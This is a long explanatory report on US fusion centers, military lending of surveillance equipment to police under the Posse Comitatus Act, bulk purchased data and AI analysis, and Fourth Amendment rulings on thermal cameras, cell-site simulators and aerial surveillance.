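The analyst also looks the person up. ASIS International's *Fusion Centers Forge Ahead* (2009) describes how this can work. Motor vehicle records and the FBI's crime database may show nothing unusual, but a commercial database may show that the person applied for credit cards from an address that no government record links to them. Another search may then show that someone living at that address is on the terrorist watch list. Suspicion of the first person then rests largely on information about someone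 else.

If the analyst sees a possible link to terrorism, the report goes into eGuardian, an FBI system that police elsewhere can search. An FBI-led task force looks into it and records its findings, which the center can share with the officer who wrote the report. The report on Gill went into eGuardian, according to a lawsuit he and four other men later brought, though prosecutors never charged him.

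The main issue in the lawsuit was how much evidence police need before they store a report. Under a federal regulation, police may keep criminal intelligence about someone in a federally funded system only if they have reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in a crime. Suspicious activity reports have a lower standard, which requires that the behavior be "reasonably indicative" of planning for terrorism or another crime. The men argued that the government had used the lower standard to get around the regulation. A federal appeals court ruled for the government in January 2019.

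The Sacramento center also provided one of the best recent examples in the centers' favor. Days before the February 2026 Super Bowl, its staff found online posts by someone who planned to fly a drone over the stadium and who had a conviction for doing so in 2017. They told the San Francisco area's center, which warned the people guarding the stadium, and police seized the drone. A stated plan and an earlier conviction are much better reasons to file a report than a web page about games. Mike Sena, who runs the San Francisco center and is president of the National Fusion Center Association, described the case in a statement for the same House hearing.

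### How military are they?

*Beyond Counterterrorism*, an academic article on the origins of fusion centers, traces them partly to intelligence-led policing, in which police use analysis to decide which people and crimes deserve attention. British police forces developed that approach in the 1990s, before the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

Some analysts come from the military. Centers can draw staff from the National Guard and Coast Guard as well as from police and companies, according to doc.surf's *Fusion Center*. That would fit Coyne and Hall's argument that people bring methods home from war and use them in new jobs. But the department's staffing figures show who employs the analysts but not where they trained, so it is hard to say how common military intelligence experience is.

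There is better evidence that fusion centers use the same software as the military. Criminal Legal News' *Understanding Fusion Centers* reports that centers have used Homeland Security grants to buy predictive policing systems from Palantir and social media monitoring from Dataminr, which sends clients alerts about breaking events. Centers also buy license plate records that other regions have collected. The Immigrant Defense Project's *DHS Open for Business* documents grants that paid for fusion centers and surveillance companies in Los Angeles, Boston, New York and Chicago. Soldiers use the same Palantir platform, so federal grants are helping police buy software from a military vendor.

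Fusion centers also gave some police analysts direct access to military intelligence. DHS's *National Network of Fusion Centers*, an archived web page, reports that the department had installed a network for secret-level information in more than 60 centers. In September 2009, the department announced that staff with security clearances at some centers could use it to read terrorism material selected by the Pentagon on the Pentagon's classified network.

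### Fingerprints from the battlefield

Military and police data are most closely connected through federal biometric databases, mostly without fusion centers. The Defense Department keeps fingerprints, iris scans and face images that troops collected abroad in its Automated Biometric Identification System. The FBI has its own database, Next Generation Identification, which police search when they book a suspect. Homeland Security has a third, with the prints of visa applicants and people who cross the border. The Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments have agreements to compare their files.

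For years the links only partly worked. In 2011, GAO reported that one Army collection device did not meet the common technical standard, so computers could not automatically compare about 630,000 military records with the FBI's.

The case of Waad Alwan shows why the departments wanted the link. Alwan, an Iraqi refugee, came to the United States in 2009 and settled in Bowling Green, Kentucky. The FBI began investigating him there, and then found his fingerprints on parts of a bomb that US troops had recovered in Iraq in 2005. He pleaded guilty to terrorism charges. The checks before his admission had missed the connection because nobody had yet examined those parts for his prints.

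The military files also include many people who did nothing wrong, because troops in Iraq and Afghanistan scanned job applicants, police recruits and villagers as well as detainees. A match may therefore mean only that someone once met an American patrol, so a police officer who sees one needs to know why the person was scanned.

### What Senate investigators found

In October 2012, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the most thorough outside review of the centers, *Federal Support for and Involvement in State and Local Fusion Centers*. The subcommittee's bipartisan staff examined the 610 draft intelligence reports that Homeland Security officers at the centers filed over 13 months in 2009 and 2010.

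Reviewers at the Department of Homeland Security canceled 188 draft reports from fusion centers, often because they contained nothing useful or might have broken rules that protect Americans' privacy. One canceled report described a leaflet that advised members of a motorcycle club to be polite to police. The department published 386 unclassified reports, of which 94 had some connection to terrorism. More than a quarter of those 94 repeated information that the FBI had already shared by a faster route. Senate investigators found no report that had uncovered a terrorist threat or helped to disrupt a plot.

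They couldn't find out what the centers had cost either. Homeland Security estimated that it had spent between $289 million and $1.4 billion from 2003 to 2011. The range is wide because the department didn't track how much of its grant money states had spent on fusion centers. San Diego's center had bought 55 flat-screen televisions, partly to watch the news.

The department called the review out of date and misleading. The department had a point about scope, because the investigators counted reports sent to the federal government and paid little attention to help for local police, which is much of what centers do. But Congress had supported the centers mainly so that their information would reach Washington, and the review is strong evidence that they failed at this, at least up to 2010.

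### The centers' own case

The department has since measured more, but few of its measures show whether the centers' work is useful. GAO urged it in 2010 to define standard performance measures, and by 2013 it had an initial set. DHS's *2019 Fusion Centers Assessment Summary of Findings* reports that the centers produced 2,119 analytic products, 17 percent more than the year before, and that 86 percent of key customers found the centers' products timely.

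Sena's statement puts the network's staff at more than 3,200 and gives more concrete examples. The night before the Super Bowl, federal officials briefed the San Francisco center on rail sabotage at the Winter Olympics in Italy, and analysts quickly wrote a bulletin for front-line staff at Bay Area agencies. In the weeks before the game, a county task force with more than 60 partner agencies ran an operation against human trafficking that reached 83 victims and led to 29 arrests. The center supplied analysts and a shared map, but it is hard to say how much of the result was due to its work.

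Sena also acknowledged that federal systems still don't connect properly with state and local ones, that several information-sharing platforms ran side by side during the Super Bowl, and that analysts enter the same data several times. The centers were supposed to solve similar problems.

No published study seems to show convincingly whether fusion centers prevent crime or terrorism. Terrorist attacks are too rare for a simple comparison, but crimes are common enough. Centers opened in different places over more than a decade, so a researcher could check whether police solved more cases after one opened nearby. The results would help a city decide whether to keep funding a center.

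### Protesters in the files

In June 2020, the group Distributed Denial of Secrets published BlueLeaks, about 269 gigabytes of files from more than 200 police agencies and fusion centers. A hacker had taken them from Netsential, a small Houston company that ran websites for many of the centers, so a breach at one contractor exposed much of the network. The files covered more than 20 years and included bank details and other personal data.

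Many of the documents were routine, but others described protest as a threat. According to The Intercept's *How Local Cops Are Running With Trump's NSPM-7 Attacks on Antifa* (2026), the hacked material showed that agencies were preoccupied with the left and neglected the far-right boogaloo movement, some of whose followers later took part in the attack on the Capitol. Reporters look for the worst documents, which could exaggerate this pattern, but the bad bulletins got past review even if they weren't typical.

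The same problem has reappeared since President Trump signed an order in September 2025 that purported to designate antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement, as a terrorist organization. A month later, the southeast Florida center sent out a 28-page bulletin that reproduced the order in full and relied heavily on right-wing activists as sources. It listed zines and inflatable animal costumes among antifa's propaganda tools and devoted a page to the National Lawyers Guild, whose members defend protesters in court. Brendan McQuade, a University of Southern Maine professor who studies the centers, told The Intercept that it read "like a target package".

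That December, analysts at the Dallas center wrote a brief about a group accused of planning bombings in California. They added two pro-Palestinian groups with no apparent link to the accused group, and acknowledged that none of the three had a known presence in Dallas. They still urged local police to watch extremist groups' social media from "ghost accounts". The White House said its policy was aimed at organized political violence. A bombing plot is clearly a proper subject for a bulletin, but sharing some of the plotters' opinions is not a good reason to include other groups.

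Fusion centers also track critics of surveillance. Bulletins reported in 404 Media's *The Government is Monitoring Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts* warn police about talk of destroying Flock's license plate cameras, which would be a crime. The bulletins also list upcoming events by DeFlock, a project that maps the cameras.

### Fewer federal officers, more immigration work

In 2025, Homeland Security planned to cut its intelligence office from about 1,000 people to 275 and send around 80 of those remaining to fusion centers, about one per center, according to Government Executive (2025). Sena warned Congress that cuts to the field staff would damage the flow of threat information, CBS News reported, and sheriffs gave a similar warning. By May 2026 the office had lost 300 staff, far fewer than planned, according to *Failure to Protect* (2026), a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental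 Affairs Committee report that is harshly critical of the administration. The 2027 budget proposal would put what remains of the office directly under the Secretary, which *Failure to Protect* argues would make its intelligence easier to politicize.

Immigration agents can use fusion centers to get around local limits on cooperation. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project argues that sanctuary states undermine their own laws by taking part in a network that gives ICE access to police data. It quotes a February 2019 message in which an ICE agent at Colorado's center wrote "Good hunting!", but one message can't show how often this happens. Closing one center to ICE might also change little, because ICE can get data in other ways. *Understanding ICE Surveillance and its Civil Rights Implications* (Gibbons-Shapiro, 2026), for example, describes bulk searches of driver's license data without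 mentioning fusion centers.

Information also flows from federal agencies to local police. 404 Media reports in *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* that Border Patrol units analyze Americans' financial activity and other data, then pass names to local police, who stop people not suspected of any specific crime. This does much the same job as a fusion center, but without the shared office or state officials.

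There is less public evidence about new AI inside the centers. Sena's list of tools includes facial recognition, plate readers, social media analysis and commercially available data, and the statement opposes a bill that would stop police from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get. A language model could help analysts discard worthless reports, which were the main problem in 2012, but it could also make such reports much easier to write.

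### Who can make a center change?

A city resident may have trouble finding out what the local fusion center holds about them. If the state police run the center, the city council may have no authority over it. The state police may say a record belongs to the FBI, and the FBI may say the center is a state body. In Virginia, a lawsuit by the privacy group EPIC uncovered an agreement between the state police and the FBI that restricted what the state could disclose under its own open-records law. EPIC's *Information Fusion Centers and Privacy* also records that Homeland Security tried in 2010 to exempt fusion center databases from key protections in the federal Privacy Act.

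Public embarrassment has led a fusion center to change its practices at least once. In early 2009, Missouri's center sent police a report on militias that listed support for third-party politicians and for the Republican congressman Ron Paul among the signs of militia membership. After the report leaked and the politicians complained, the state highway patrol withdrew it and required senior officials to review future reports. The patrol could act quickly because one agency clearly ran the center.

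Courts have had some effect when someone's case depended on a center's data. An immigration judge denied asylum to Cristian Diaz Ortiz, a young Salvadoran, after relying on a gang database kept by Boston's fusion center. The database gave him points mainly for being seen with people police believed were gang members. In January 2022, a federal appeals court threw out the decision because nobody had shown that the points were a reliable sign of gang membership. The ruling made the database less useful to immigration lawyers but didn't order the center to stop keeping it.

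Staff who object to a fusion center's practices risk retaliation. George Loder, a Maine state police detective, claimed that the state's fusion center had illegally collected data on gun buyers and protesters and that the police had punished him for complaining. In 2022 a federal jury awarded him $300,000 for the retaliation. The jury did not have to decide whether the center's files were legal.

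## When may the armed forces lend surveillance to police?

The armed forces can help police directly, and they own sensors that no police department has, such as reconnaissance planes, satellites and long-range radar. The main legal limit on this help is the Posse Comitatus Act. Congress passed it in 1878 to stop the federal government from sending troops to guard polling places in the South, where they had protected Black men's right to vote. The Latin name refers to the citizens a sheriff could summon to help enforce the law.

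Anyone who willfully uses the armed forces to "execute the laws" faces a fine or up to two years in prison, unless the Constitution or Congress has expressly authorized it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters*, there have been only a handful of known prosecutions, and in practice compliance comes mostly from the military's self-restraint.

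The Act doesn't mention surveillance, so judges have had to decide when watching people for the police counts as executing the law. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Opinion Granting Injunctive Relief* (2025) sets out the usual tests, under which the military may not exercise compulsory power over people, take a direct and active part in enforcement, or "pervade the activities of civilian authorities". A soldier who makes arrests for the police would normally break the law, but a federal appeals court decided in 1986 that Air Force staff had not broken it by telling civilian authorities about an unidentified plane.

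The Defense Department's rules are stricter than the Act. A 2020 document published by the Oregon Legislature lists surveillance, searches and arrests among the things troops generally may not do for police. But Congress has made exceptions that allow a great deal of surveillance.

### What the exceptions permit

The most important exception for surveillance is a 1981 law on military cooperation with police. It followed years of uncertainty about whether the military had acted legally during a 1973 standoff at Wounded Knee, South Dakota, where Native American activists occupied the village for ten weeks. The Army lent armored vehicles to the federal agents surrounding the village. Defendants charged with obstructing those agents argued that the military's help had been illegal. One judge held that lending equipment and flying photographic reconnaissance were lawful because they were passive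 forms of help. Another acquitted defendants because soldiers' involvement left a reasonable doubt about whether the agents had been acting lawfully.

Congress largely settled the matter in favor of lending. Under the 1981 law and later additions, the military may:

- give police information it collects during normal training or operations
- lend them equipment and facilities, and train them to use the equipment
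- supply people to operate and maintain equipment for listed purposes, which include aerial reconnaissance and tracking planes and ships

The law even requires the military to consider what police want to know when it plans training. But troops may not directly take part in a search, seizure or arrest, and the Pentagon must refuse a loan that would harm military readiness. The military may track vehicles and people on the ground only within 25 miles of the border, and only if it first detected them outside the country. The tracking limits don't apply to aerial reconnaissance, which the law lists separately.

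In October 2002, the Army lent surveillance planes and their crews to the search for the Washington-area sniper. Soldiers flew the planes over the suburbs and operated the sensors. Federal agents on board passed what they saw to police on the ground, and civilians decided what to do with the results.

The Insurrection Act permits much more, because it lets troops enforce the law themselves. The president can invoke it when a state asks for help, when unlawful obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or when violence deprives people of their constitutional rights and the state is unable or unwilling to protect them. The act does not specifically address surveillance, so a president who invoked it could probably order troops to watch people as well as arrest them, subject to the Constitution and other laws.

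The Posse Comitatus Act covers National Guard members only when the president calls them into federal service. They usually answer to a governor instead, and can then do police work if state law allows it, according to the Brennan Center's *The Posse Comitatus Act, Explained*. In 2016, the Texas National Guard spent more than $373,000 on two cell-site simulators for its surveillance planes, to use in drug investigations, according to the Texas Observer. If active-duty soldiers had done the same, it would at least have raised a question under the Act.

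### Who owned the equipment, and who operated it

On May 29, 2020, four days after a police officer murdered George Floyd, US Customs and Border Protection flew a Predator B drone, the model the Air Force calls the MQ-9 Reaper, over the protests in Minneapolis. The Posse Comitatus Act didn't apply because a civilian agency owned and operated the drone. The agency said that the drone was unarmed, that federal law enforcement had asked for live video, and that the drone left once it was no longer needed. The New York Times later reported that the Department of Homeland Security, the agency's parent department, had used planes, helicopters and drones to film protests in 15 cities.

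The National Guard also watched some of the 2020 protests. Its crews flew RC-26B reconnaissance planes that belonged to the military. The Air Force's inspector general investigated and concluded that the cameras could not identify individuals, but that military rules required the Guard to get the Defense Secretary's approval first. The border agency's drone needed no military approval, even though it had a more direct combat history.

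The military has done much more at the southern border since January 2025, when President Trump declared an emergency there on his first day in office. The Army sent Stryker armored vehicles, whose crews use thermal sights to spot people crossing and then radio the Border Patrol. Navy and Air Force reconnaissance planes flew along the border. In March 2025, Reuters reported that the Pentagon had also assigned two intelligence agencies that run satellites and analyze their images to watch the border. In these cases the military owned and operated the equipment and border agents made most of the arrests, which fits the 1981 law fairly well.

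The administration also found a way to let soldiers detain people. Starting in April 2025, it put strips of land along the border under military control as "national defense areas". These strips are legally part of military bases, so anyone who crosses one is trespassing, and troops can hold trespassers until civilian officers arrive.

Thousands of troops were on the streets of Los Angeles in June 2025, but the MQ-9 drones overhead again belonged to Customs and Border Protection, whose own staff flew them. The Department of Homeland Security posted some of the footage on social media. Responsible Statecraft reports that Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from the city, introduced a bill to bar military-grade drones from watching protests. Such a rule would cover a gap in the Posse Comitatus Act because it would apply to the type of aircraft, regardless of who flies it.

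An unusual loan became public in February 2026, when the Federal Aviation Administration suddenly closed the airspace over El Paso, Texas, and reopened it within hours. The agency first blamed drones flown by Mexican cartels. News organizations then reported that civilian border officers had fired an anti-drone laser, lent by the Pentagon, at what turned out to be a party balloon, without properly coordinating with the aviation agency. Later that month, members of Congress said that the military had used a laser to shoot down a Customs and Border Protection drone near the border.

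A loan like the one near El Paso appears lawful under the 1981 law, which allows the Pentagon to lend equipment and train the borrowers. The danger was to passenger planes, and the authority to act belonged to the agency responsible for air safety.

### New powers to disable drones

Until recently, a city police department that jammed a drone's signal or took over its controls risked breaking federal laws against damaging aircraft and intercepting communications. Only a few federal departments were exempt. In December 2025, Congress extended this exemption to state and local police in the annual defense act. Officers must first complete federal training and may use only federally approved equipment.

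Police had asked for this for years, with good reason. A drone can carry a bomb over a stadium wall or drugs into a prison, and there are far too few federal teams to cover every event. The government also put $500 million toward state and local defenses against drones ahead of the 2026 World Cup, according to Responsible Statecraft. That money lets police buy the kind of equipment that armies developed quickly in Ukraine and the Middle East, so most departments won't need to borrow it from the military.

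Counter-drone equipment is also surveillance equipment. Police have to detect a drone before they can stop it, and many systems do this by reading the radio link between the drone and its controller, which can reveal the drone's serial number and its pilot's location. The pilot might be someone planning an attack or a journalist filming the police at a protest. The federal law on these systems doesn't require a warrant, but it generally bars agencies from keeping intercepted communications for more than 180 days, with exceptions such as investigations.

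### The Los Angeles ruling

In June 2025, after protests against immigration raids, Trump called 4,000 members of the California National Guard into federal service and sent about 700 Marines to Los Angeles. California sued. In September, after a three-day trial, District Judge Charles Breyer ruled that the deployment had violated the Posse Comitatus Act.

Most of the evidence concerned soldiers on the ground. Troops blocked roads near raids in Long Beach and Carpinteria, and about 80 of them waited in military vehicles around MacArthur Park while federal agents marched through it. At a marijuana farm in Mecca, more than 140 miles from downtown Los Angeles, over 300 troops supported about 200 agents, although there was no specific threat. The troops' training material listed twelve law enforcement functions that the Act forbids. Commanders then told them that four of these (security patrols,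 traffic control, crowd control and riot control) were allowed if the purpose was to protect federal property, staff or work, but Breyer found no such exception in the law.

In one exhibit, a June 10 email, an Army representative told federal agencies how to word their requests for troops. They should write "protection" instead of "security", and "detect, monitor, and report" instead of "surveillance". The representative added that troops could not carry out a request that could not be put in terms of protection.

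Breyer treated this as an attempt to get around the Act, and it helped persuade him that the violations were willful. A more charitable reading is that the Army was steering agencies toward help it believed was lawful. The replacement phrase is close to the wording of the laws on military support, which permit "detection, monitoring, and communication" of certain traffic. Under either phrase, a soldier who watches a crowd and reports what he sees is doing the same thing.

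Judge Breyer barred troops in California from arrests, apprehensions, crowd control and similar work, but let them stay at federal buildings, according to The Signal's *Appeals court temporarily lifts restrictions on Trump's LA National Guard deployment* (2025). Two days later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order.

In its *Brief for Appellants* (2025), the U.S. Department of Justice sets out the government's main arguments on appeal. It argues that the Act is a criminal law, so a state can't sue to enforce it. It also argues that Congress allowed troops to execute the laws when it let the president call up the Guard for that purpose. Finally, it denies that the troops enforced the law, since they didn't investigate crimes, make arrests or carry out warrants, and it says a security perimeter is only protection.

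The first argument would matter most for surveillance. If only prosecutors can enforce the Act, the Justice Department decides whether to bring a case over an unlawful loan of surveillance, and it answers to the president, who may have approved the loan. Breyer answered that courts have long been able to order officials to stop breaking the law, and that California would otherwise have no remedy.

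The appeals court has not settled any of this. In January 2026, the Ninth Circuit put the appeal on hold until it had resolved related cases (*Order*, 2026), and the appeal appears to be still on hold. One of those cases ended in California's favor on October 23, when a divided panel ruled that Trump had probably acted illegally in calling up the Guard. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, writes that the ruling has little immediate effect because the deployment ended months ago, but that it confirms courts can review such decisions. The ruling concerns when a president may take control of the Guard, and doesn't decide what troops may do under federal command or whether they may run sensors for police.

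### Has the Act ever blocked a loan?

No court seems to have used the Posse Comitatus Act to stop the military from lending surveillance equipment to police. Courts have generally allowed passive help, such as the Navy providing ships and backup for a drug search at sea and, in another case, holding an FBI prisoner on board. The Wounded Knee acquittals came closest to penalizing a loan, but the judge was troubled by the involvement of soldiers, and the standoff was already over.

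In *United States v. Dreyer*, a Naval Criminal Investigative Service agent used software to look for child pornography on file-sharing networks. He searched computers across Washington state, without limiting the search to people connected with the military, and passed what he found about one man to local police. In 2015 the full Ninth Circuit ruled that the search broke the rules on military involvement in policing, but it still allowed prosecutors to use the evidence, so the man's conviction stood. The case would probably have come out differently if the Navy had given the software to local police and trained them to use it, instead of its own agent running the search.

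Court records may understate the Act's effect, because when a military lawyer turns down a sheriff's request for a reconnaissance plane, there is usually no lawsuit and often no public record. The Congressional Research Service's account of military restraint suggests that such refusals happen, and many officers take the rule seriously. In Los Angeles, an Army official who had taught the subject for years warned at the first briefing that federalized troops could not enforce the law, and everyone present agreed. But commanders then received different instructions from the top of the department, which shows that this kind of restraint protects people only while senior officials want it to.

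### Military intelligence and Americans

Separate rules cover military intelligence units, and they exist because of a scandal. In the late 1960s, Army intelligence agents watched protest groups and kept files on the lawful political activity of an estimated 100,000 Americans. Christopher Pyle, a former Army captain, exposed the program in 1970. Some of the people affected sued, but in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) the Supreme Court held that feeling deterred from speaking was not enough to show a specific injury. The case ended without a ruling on whether the surveillance had been legal.

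The Pentagon itself had by then restricted the practice. Its current rules, under a 1981 presidential order, let an intelligence unit deliberately collect information about Americans only if the unit needs it for an authorized mission and it falls into a listed category, such as terrorism or threats to military personnel. The unit must use the least intrusive method that will work, and it may not collect information just to monitor lawful protest.

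One of the permitted categories is publicly available information, which the Pentagon's manual defines to include anything the public can get by subscription or purchase. The definition made sense for newspapers and telephone directories, but it can also cover large commercial datasets, such as the movements of millions of phones. The unit must still have a mission that calls for the data, and extra safeguards apply to large collections, but no judge is involved.

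### Buying data and reading it in bulk

Many phone apps record the phone's location and sell it through advertising companies and brokers. A broker's file typically contains an advertising number for each phone, with times and coordinates. The file doesn't include names, but they are easy to recover, because the place where a phone stays overnight is probably its owner's home, and property records show who lives there.

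The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's location from a phone company. In 2021, the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not think the ruling applied to data it bought. The agency said it kept data on American phones in a separate database, which its staff had searched five times in two and a half years, each time with special permission. These searches were rare, but the agency's own officials approved them and could approve more.

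Finding a home address in location data takes only ordinary software. Written material, such as social media posts, product reviews and court filings, was harder to use until recently because somebody had to read it. Language models can now read it, turn a post into entries in a table, link accounts under different names that probably belong to one person, and summarize what that person believes and whom they know. In a 2023 study, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave GPT-4, now far out of date, the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to infer details such as where they lived and what they earned. Its first guess was right about 85 percent of the time. It cost around a hundredth as much as human workers and took far less time.

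Suppose an agency holds 10,000 words about each of a million people. An analyst who reads 250 words a minute would need 40 minutes per person, or about 670,000 hours in total, which is more than 300 years of full-time work. If a model costs $2 per million words, it can read all of it for $20,000. An agency is unlikely to pay 300 analysts for a year to read about people who are not suspected of anything, so the cost of analysts used to limit this kind of surveillance even where the law allowed it.

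Automated analysis on this scale also produces mistakes in large numbers. If the model attributes somebody else's posts to one person in a hundred, 10,000 of the million summaries will be wrong, and the people they describe will probably never see them.

### Does existing law suffice?

During the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, its chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans and that such surveillance was already illegal. The argument has some merit. The Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, a 1978 law requires a court's approval for most wiretapping of Americans for intelligence purposes, and the Pentagon's own rules forbid spying on protesters. The military also has legitimate uses for data it can buy, such as finding out whether phone records reveal where its troops are stationed, and foreign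 governments and advertisers can buy the same data.

Critics answer that these laws mostly control how the government obtains information, and that it can avoid most of them by buying data. "Mass surveillance" has no general definition in US law, so an agency can sincerely deny doing it while analyzing purchased data about millions of people. Patel (2026) argues in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* that the Pentagon's access to commercial language models gives it a powerful surveillance tool that could be used against Americans.

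There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has used language models on bulk data about Americans at home. The critics' case is about what the rules would allow, and on that point they have the better argument. The Pentagon can rewrite its manual without Congress, and people who don't know that an agency has bought their data will find it hard to show the injury that the Supreme Court required in *Laird*. The Posse Comitatus Act would offer some protection if military analysts regularly searched the data for police, since that would look much like *Dreyer*. It would offer much less if the Pentagon lent police the software and let them run the searches themselves.

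## Which military-derived surveillance have courts stopped?

The main federal limit on police who run a surveillance device themselves is the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches and usually requires police to get a judge's warrant first. The Posse Comitatus Act doesn't apply to them, even if the army lent them the device. Courts have applied the Fourth Amendment to three surveillance technologies with military roots. Police can still point a thermal camera at a home or use a cell-site simulator to find a phone, but courts have told them to get a warrant first. Courts also ruled against planes that film a whole city, but by then Baltimore had already stopped flying them.

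### When does watching become a search?

An officer who watches someone walk down the street isn't legally conducting a search, so the officer needs no warrant or particular reason. Courts used to decide what counted as a search mainly by asking whether police had trespassed on private property. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which the FBI had attached a listening device to the outside of a phone booth, police also conduct a search when they violate a person's expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. A judge may issue a warrant only if there is a fair probability of finding evidence, and the warrant must specify what police will search.

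Two older lines of cases exclude much surveillance from this protection. The first holds that people can't expect much privacy in what they do in public, so in 1983 the Supreme Court let police follow a car from Minnesota to Wisconsin using a radio beeper hidden in its cargo. The second, from the 1970s, concerned bank records and dialed phone numbers and established the third-party doctrine, under which people who give information to a company take the risk that the company will pass it to the government. Applied strictly, the two doctrines would let police collect almost anything that a street camera or a phone app records.

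### A thermal camera outside a house

Armed forces paid for much of the early development of thermal cameras, which detect the heat of people and vehicles in the dark. At 3:20 a.m. on January 16, 1992, a federal agent used one to scan Danny Kyllo's home in Florence, Oregon, from a parked car. The garage roof and a side wall were unusually warm, which suggested that someone was growing marijuana under lamps inside. The agent used the scan, some tips and Kyllo's utility bills to get a warrant, and agents found more than 100 plants.

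In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that scanning a home with a thermal camera was a search. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that police search a home when they use technology to learn something about its interior that they could otherwise have learned only by going in, at least if the technology is not "in general public use". The government had argued that the camera only measured heat that had already left the house and showed nothing intimate. Scalia answered that the device in the phone booth case had also picked up only sound that had left the booth, and that in a home "all details are intimate details".

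Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting, thought heat leaving a house was as public as snow melting on its roof. He also objected to the words "general public use", because manufacturers had already made thousands of similar cameras and anyone could rent one by calling a toll-free number. Stevens called the test "somewhat perverse" because its protection would disappear as a device became easier to get, even though the threat to privacy would grow. Scalia replied that this factor came from earlier cases about planes, and that thermal imaging was clearly not yet routine.

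A thermal camera that plugs into a phone costs a few hundred dollars. If a court decided that such cameras were in general public use, police might no longer need a warrant to point one at a house. A company that sells a battlefield sensor to hunters and home inspectors may therefore be weakening everyone's constitutional protection against police who use the same sensor, probably without thinking about it.

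Scalia wanted a rule that would cover more advanced devices, and mentioned a "radar flashlight" that the Justice Department was helping to develop to detect people through walls. Police later got such devices, and in 2013 US marshals in Wichita, Kansas, used a handheld radar to check whether a wanted man was home before they went in. A federal appeals court upheld the search in 2014 because the officers had other good reasons to think he was there. Judge Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, warned in the court's opinion that the radar raised serious constitutional questions, but the court didn't have to answer them.

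### Cell-site simulators and the FBI's secrecy agreement

The cell-site simulator, which reached police through vendor reuse, works because phones look for the strongest signal. When police switch one on, nearby phones respond with their identification numbers. If police know the identification number of a suspect's phone, they drive around and compare the strength and direction of its signal from several places until they narrow its location to a building. A smaller handheld device can then lead them to the right apartment. If they don't know the number, they can run the simulator in several places where the suspect has been and look for a phone that appears every time.

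Police have good reason to value the device, which can find a fugitive or a kidnapped child within hours. For years, the FBI required police departments to sign a nondisclosure agreement before they could buy one. Baltimore's agreement, signed in 2011, barred police from describing the device in court and committed prosecutors to drop a case if the FBI asked, rather than reveal it. The FBI argued that criminals would learn to avoid the device if they knew how it worked.

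The agreements affected criminal cases. In Tallahassee, Florida, prosecutors had charged several young men with using BB guns to rob a marijuana dealer of about $130 worth of the drug. One of them, Tadrae McKenzie, faced at least four years in prison. A judge ordered the police to show the defense their simulator, and shortly before the deadline prosecutors offered McKenzie a deal for six months' probation. In Baltimore, a detective testified in April 2015 that the police department had used a simulator about 4,300 times since 2007. Few of the people convicted in those cases are likely to have known that the police had used one.

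A Maryland appeals court was the first to rule against warrantless use of cell-site simulators, in *State v. Andrews* (March 2016). Baltimore police were looking for Kerron Andrews over a shooting, and used a simulator to trace him to a house, where they found him on a couch with a gun in the cushions. They had a court order, but it was the kind that lets police record which numbers a phone calls, and they hadn't made clear in their application that they would use a simulator. The court threw out the gun as evidence. That July, William Pauley, a federal judge in New York, threw out drugs that agents had found after using a simulator to locate an apartment. Pauley relied on *Kyllo* because the device revealed something about the inside of a home and the public doesn't generally own one.

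The Justice Department changed its rules before either ruling. In September 2015, after press reports and questions from senators, it told agents to get a warrant before using a simulator, except in emergencies and a few other exceptional circumstances. When agents are looking for a known phone, they must delete all other data as soon as they find the phone, and at least once a day. They may not use the device to collect calls or messages. Homeland Security adopted a similar policy a month later.

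These policies don't bind local police unless they are working with federal agents, and a new attorney general could withdraw the Justice Department's policy. In 2023, Homeland Security's inspector general found that the Secret Service and ICE had not always followed the law or their own policies on cell-site simulators.

The Supreme Court has never decided a case about cell-site simulators. L3Harris, the successor to Harris, has stopped selling them to local police, and some departments have replaced their Harris devices with equipment from a Canadian manufacturer. In 2025, ICE signed a contract worth more than $800,000 for vehicles fitted with simulators.

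### Phone records and "the whole" of a person's movements

The Supreme Court's reasoning about phone companies' location records, which have no military history, decided the case over Baltimore's planes. The Supreme Court case involved Timothy Carpenter, a suspect in a series of robberies of Radio Shack and T-Mobile stores around Detroit. Prosecutors got his phone's location records with a court order that required only "reasonable grounds" to think they were relevant. The records covered 127 days and contained 12,898 locations, about 101 a day.

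In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a five-justice Supreme Court majority that police conducted a search when they obtained a suspect's phone location records. Police had always been able to follow a suspect, but doing so for weeks was so expensive that they rarely did it, and people reasonably expected that they wouldn't. Phone records removed the expense. They also let police reconstruct up to five years of movements by someone they had no reason to suspect at the time. Roberts declined to apply the third-party doctrine because people don't really choose to share their location, since a phone creates the record just by being switched on.

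The government, and Justice Anthony Kennedy in dissent, argued that these were ordinary business records and fairly imprecise, since each entry placed Carpenter within an area of an eighth of a square mile to four square miles. Roberts answered that the government had found the records precise enough to use in its closing argument, and that the technology was improving.

The majority held that getting seven days of records was a search, but did not decide whether getting records for a shorter period was one. Roberts called the decision "a narrow one" and said it did not address real-time phone tracking, ordinary security cameras, or national security methods. The Defense Intelligence Agency could therefore argue, as the last section described, that the ruling didn't cover location data the agency had bought.

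### The planes over Baltimore

Wide-area aerial surveillance means continuously filming a whole city or district from the air, so that analysts can trace movements backward and forward in time. In 2006, Ross McNutt, an Air Force officer, led the development of Angel Fire, a system of this kind meant to deal with roadside bombs in Iraq. When a bomb went off, analysts could go back through the images to see who had planted it and where they had come from. Marines began using the system in Iraq in 2007. McNutt later founded an Ohio company, Persistent Surveillance Systems, to sell the same method to police for much the same purpose, a clear example of vendor reuse.

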